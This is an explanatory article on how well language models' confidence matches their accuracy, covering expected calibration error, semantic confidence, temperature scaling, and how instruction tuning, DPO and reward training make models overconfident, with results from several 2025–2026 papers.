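To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group questions by the model's confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighting each group by its share of the questions. Suppose a model has 90% confidence on 60 questions and gets 45 right (75%), and has 50% confidence on another 40 and gets 20 right (50%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

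A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and has 60% confidence on every question has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two, as the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one.

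With greedy decoding, all ten replies are the same, so semantic confidence is 100% for every question and the ECE equals the share of wrong answers. The ECE therefore depends on the sampler's settings. If a model gives three one-word answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its confidence in the most likely answer is 91% at T = 0.5 and 52% at T = 2. At T = 1 without truncation, semantic confidence is an estimate, from samples, of the total probability that the weights give to every wording of the answer, so poor calibration at that setting is a fault of the weights. If a model is well calibrated at that setting, lowering the temperature makes it overconfident.

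### Why predicting text should calibrate meanings

Base models learn only to predict tokens, so it isn't obvious that their semantic confidence should be calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why it might be. Suppose a base model is 70% confident in its top answer to each of a set of questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. Pre-training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the real text. Lowering the total probability of the top answer from 0.7 to 0.6, and scaling up the other answers to match, would cut the part of the loss that depends on this choice from 0.696 to 0.673, and the change is simple enough that training should make it.

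Semantic confidence is provably perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower the loss. The rest of the argument is less certain because it assumes that pre-training finds every improvement that is easy to learn, and that this adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it writes anything, how likely its reply is to contain each answer.

The model needs this foresight because it can change the probability of a whole answer only through the next token. To multiply the weight of the top answer by a factor f, it has to multiply the probability of each possible next token by the following amount and then rescale:

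1 + (f − 1) · g

Here g is the chance that a reply continuing with that token will give the top answer. Lowering the top answer's probability from 0.7 to 0.6 requires an f of about 0.64. If the top answer is Canberra, the token "Canberra" has a g of 1, so the model multiplies its probability by 0.64. "Sydney" has a g of 0, which gives a factor of 1. "The", which could begin any of the answers, might have a g of 0.7, which gives a factor of about 0.75.

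To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's own final answers directly from the question. This training didn't require the correct answers. The original models were well calibrated where their answers were easy to predict.

They then ran more than 650 calibration tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 replies per question at T = 1. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two factual ones. When asked for a short answer or a single sentence, nearly all the base models were well calibrated, however small or inaccurate they were. The theory doesn't guarantee this for questions about popular misconceptions, such as those in TruthfulQA, which differ from ordinary text.

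### How reasoning and rewards break it

Base models that reasoned step by step before answering maths questions were underconfident. A model can't easily predict its final answer before it has done the working, so the theory no longer applies. Suppose each reply reaches the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong answers are all different. The most common answer will almost always be right, but its semantic confidence will be only 70%. This miscalibration is fairly harmless, and a user who sees only one reply still gets the right answer 70% of the time.

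Models trained further to follow instructions were more often overconfident, which is a more serious problem. Rewarding correct answers can cause this. Suppose a model's first choice on similar questions is right 70% of the time, its second 20% and its third 10%. If each correct answer earns a reward of 1, sampling in those proportions earns 0.54 on average, while always giving the first choice earns 0.70. The reward therefore favours being 100% confident in an answer that is right 70% of the time. A KL penalty limits this shift but doesn't reverse it.

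Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pre-training, so it should harm calibration less than DPO does. In one family of models built on Mistral-7B, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than the version that was also trained with DPO.

### Near-certain errors after alignment

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, use a different measure of confidence, which needs no sampling. They take the greedy answer and calculate the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

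confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n)^(1/n)

This measure depends on wording as well as meaning. A sentence of 11 tokens can score 0.95 although its total probability is only 0.57. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one city, but splits it between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", can get a low score. The results are therefore not directly comparable with those for semantic confidence.

They asked five base models and their aligned versions 22,267 factual questions and counted near-certain errors, meaning wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. Two people checked 500 of these errors from the aligned models and confirmed 98.6% as false. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, give the share of near-certain answers that were wrong.

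| Model | Near-certain errors, base | Near-certain errors, aligned | Share wrong, base | Share wrong, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The aligned models made 10 to 35 times as many near-certain errors as the base models, partly because they gave more near-certain answers overall. But if a confidence of 0.95 or more is accurate, at most 5% of these answers should be wrong. All the base models met that standard, and none of the aligned models did.

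The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Qwen3-8B's near-certain errors rose 35-fold in one of the paper's comparisons but tenfold, from 92 to 924, in another. The paper's results also conflict on whether the aligned models were more or less accurate overall than their base models.

Huang and colleagues also followed one model, Tülu 3 8B, through its training. Its answers stayed about three tokens long, so length can't explain the change.

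| Stage | Near-certain errors, share of all questions | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.28% | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.16% | 8% |
| After DPO | 2.79% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 3.83% | 13% |

The increase after supervised fine-tuning seems to conflict with the theory that this kind of training preserves calibration. The different measure may explain this. The theory also predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training data, and the fine-tuning examples may have had little in common with the test questions.

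Some of the overconfidence comes from the prompt. When Huang and colleagues removed the chat template, the markers that normally surround a user's message, near-certain errors fell to 53% of their previous number for Mistral-7B, 41% for Qwen3-8B and 17% for Llama-3-8B. The models still made 4 to 14 times as many of these errors as their base versions. The researchers conclude that the weights account for most of the overconfidence, but by this count only the Mistral result supports "most".

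### Can sampling expose these errors?

If a model gave a wrong answer only slightly more probability than the right one, repeated sampling would often produce the right one. At T = 0.7, 68.4% of Mistral-7B's near-certain errors persisted, and the correct answer appeared in only 7.1% of cases. At T = 1, the figures were 44.1% and 12.4%. Some persistence is expected, because the researchers selected these errors for their high probability.

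*Semantic entropy* is a common way to turn repeated samples into a warning:

semantic entropy = −Σ_c P(c) · ln P(c)

Semantic entropy is calculated from P(c), the share of replies with meaning c. Seven replies of Canberra, two of Sydney and one of Melbourne give an entropy of 0.80, and ten replies with the same meaning give zero. Semantic entropy separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for aligned ones, barely better than guessing.

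Huang and colleagues then tested five remedies that do not change the weights, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers that the model had given with near certainty. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Remedy | Errors removed | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to admit uncertainty | 5.6% | 65.2% |
| Asking the model to review its answer | 4.9% | 81.4% |
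| Comparing ten samples | 6.8% | 97.4% |
| Contrasting layers with DoLa | 8.3% | 97.1% |
| Rejecting answers with high entropy | 4.8% | 97.0% |

Even with the best result, DoLa would lose almost three correct answers for each error it removed in ordinary use, because the aligned Llama-3.1-8B gives about eight near-certain correct answers for every near-certain error.

The weights retain some information about which answers are wrong. In a Mistral-7B model after ten rounds of DPO, a linear probe on a middle layer separated near-certain correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.77, about the same as in the base model (0.75). The entropy of the aligned model's next-token probabilities also gave a weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.54 for agreement among ten samples. Ten samples are too few to distinguish a probability of 0.96 from one of 0.999, so reading the probabilities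 directly reveals more than sampling from them.

Rephrasing a question can add information that repeating it doesn't. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew one reply to each of six paraphrases instead of six replies to the same wording. This better indicated which answers were wrong, without reducing accuracy. Paraphrasing can expose an error that depends on the question's wording, but a wrong answer that the model gives to every paraphrase will still look certain.

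### What temperature can repair

The standard fix for an overconfident model is *temperature scaling*. A developer takes questions with known answers and chooses the temperature at which the model gives those answers the highest probability overall. Mattei and Loureiro prove that there is a single best temperature, provided the model's top choice is wrong at least once and its options aren't all tied. If the model gets every question right, the best fit is a temperature of zero, which makes the model completely certain. Fitting the temperature on a small set of easy questions can therefore make overconfidence worse.

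Suppose a model chooses between two answers, always gives its first choice a probability of 0.95, and is right 75% of the time. A temperature of about 2.7 lowers the confidence to 0.75 and the ECE from 0.20 to zero. It is better to use this temperature only to calculate the reported confidence. If the decoder also used it to draw the answers, it would pick its second choice more often, and accuracy would fall from 72.5% at T = 1 to 62.5%. Greedy decoding would give 75% accuracy at either temperature.

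The repaired model is still as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its AUROC remains 0.5. With more than two options, changing the temperature can change which of two questions has the higher confidence, but it uses no information about which answers are correct. The order of the answers to each question stays the same.

Raising the temperature also does little to bring out the right answer. Huang and colleagues report that when the aligned Mistral-7B made a near-certain error about an obscure fact, the first token of the true answer had a median rank of 42. For better-known facts, the median rank was 6.

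The right temperature can also differ between tasks. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models using step-by-step reasoning were underconfident on school maths problems and overconfident on a harder set. Correcting this would require a lower temperature for the school problems and a higher one for the harder set.

### Drawing from a requested distribution

Calibration can also mean producing random outputs with the right frequencies. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for random numbers from named probability distributions, such as the Poisson. They compared changing the temperature with fine-tuning the weights.

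Raising the temperature is a poor way to correct calibration because it makes invalid answers more likely along with underused valid ones. Suppose someone asks for a random number from 1 to 10, and the model gives "7" a probability of 0.90 and each of the other nine numbers 0.01. The remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over 10,000 invalid tokens. At T = 2, "7" is hardly more common than the other nine numbers combined, but 84% of the outputs are invalid. Truncation would remove the invalid tokens here, but in general it can't produce the valid answers in the requested proportions.

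Baldelli and colleagues found no temperature at which the original models matched the fine-tuned ones on both the validity and the distribution of their outputs. Even when they chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, only the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, did better without fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on 24 kinds of distribution typically cut the error on 12 new kinds to between a quarter and a half of its original level. Training on randomly drawn numbers with the ordinary next-token loss worked about as well as training on the exact probabilities. The fine-tuned models also tended to give more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city, but their arithmetic reasoning generally got worse. These results don't show that the models became better at judging whether a factual answer is correct.

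### Why long texts drift

A model that is well calibrated on short answers can still go wrong over a long text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study *entropy calibration*, which requires two averages to be equal:

average of −ln p(y) over the model's own texts = average of −ln p(y) over human texts

The left side is the model's entropy, which measures how uncertain it is about its own writing, and the right side is its log loss, which measures how poorly it predicts human writing. In base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, entropy per token rose as texts grew longer, while log loss stayed level or fell slightly.

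The weights and the sampler together cause the drift. In pre-training the model only continues human text, but in use it continues its own. One odd token can therefore lead it into unfamiliar text, where it becomes less certain and more likely to produce another.

Larger models had only slightly lower calibration error on stories and encyclopedia articles. At the rate Cao and colleagues consider typical for such text, reducing the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. The error fell faster on computer code, perhaps because rare tokens make up a smaller share of code.

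Lowering the temperature reduces the entropy but increases the log loss, because the model gives less probability to much of what people write. Instruction tuning has the same effects, and it left the largest models with too little entropy. Both methods make long texts more coherent but less varied.

Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their method adjusts each token's probability according to how uncertain the rest of the text would be:

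new p(token) ∝ p(token)^(1+α) · exp( −α · H(token) )

H(token) is the predicted entropy of everything that would follow the token, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. The first factor alone is ordinary temperature. With a positive α, the second makes the decoder less likely to choose tokens with a high H. If the predictions of H are accurate enough, the method calibrates the entropy without increasing the log loss. It isn't practical, because it needs a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

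### Training for calibration

Overconfidence that comes from training may be easier to prevent during training than to correct afterwards. The DPO loss for a pair of replies is −ln σ(m), where m measures how far training has raised the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The loss keeps falling as m grows, so training always pushes somewhat towards a wider gap, even when the starting model hasn't learned the facts involved. Huang and colleagues cap m, with a lower cap when the starting model is more uncertain. Once m reaches the cap, that pair no longer affects the weights.

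The test used Mistral-7B-Instruct, which began with 1,615 near-certain errors. After one pass through the training data, the ceiling made little difference (1,591 errors, against 1,630 for standard DPO). After eight passes, the model had 2,409 errors with standard DPO and 1,559 with the ceiling, or 35.3% fewer. The ceiling mainly prevents damage from unusually long training and removes few of the errors already present. Even with the ceiling, calibration got worse, as the ECE rose from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten.

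A model can also state its confidence, for example by writing "I'm 70% sure". The decoder samples that number like any other text, so it can change between samples. Nakkiran and colleagues leave open whether some kinds of training make such statements calibrated. One discouraging sign is that the instruction to admit uncertainty, listed in the table of remedies, removed over a third of the model's near-certain correct answers but under 6% of its errors.

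Rewarding only correct answers gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately. One alternative is to subtract a penalty for misplaced confidence:

reward = y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, stating 100% confidence scores 0.40 on average, while stating 70% scores 0.49. For any chance p of being correct, the average score is highest when c = p, where it equals p². Because p² grows with p, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.
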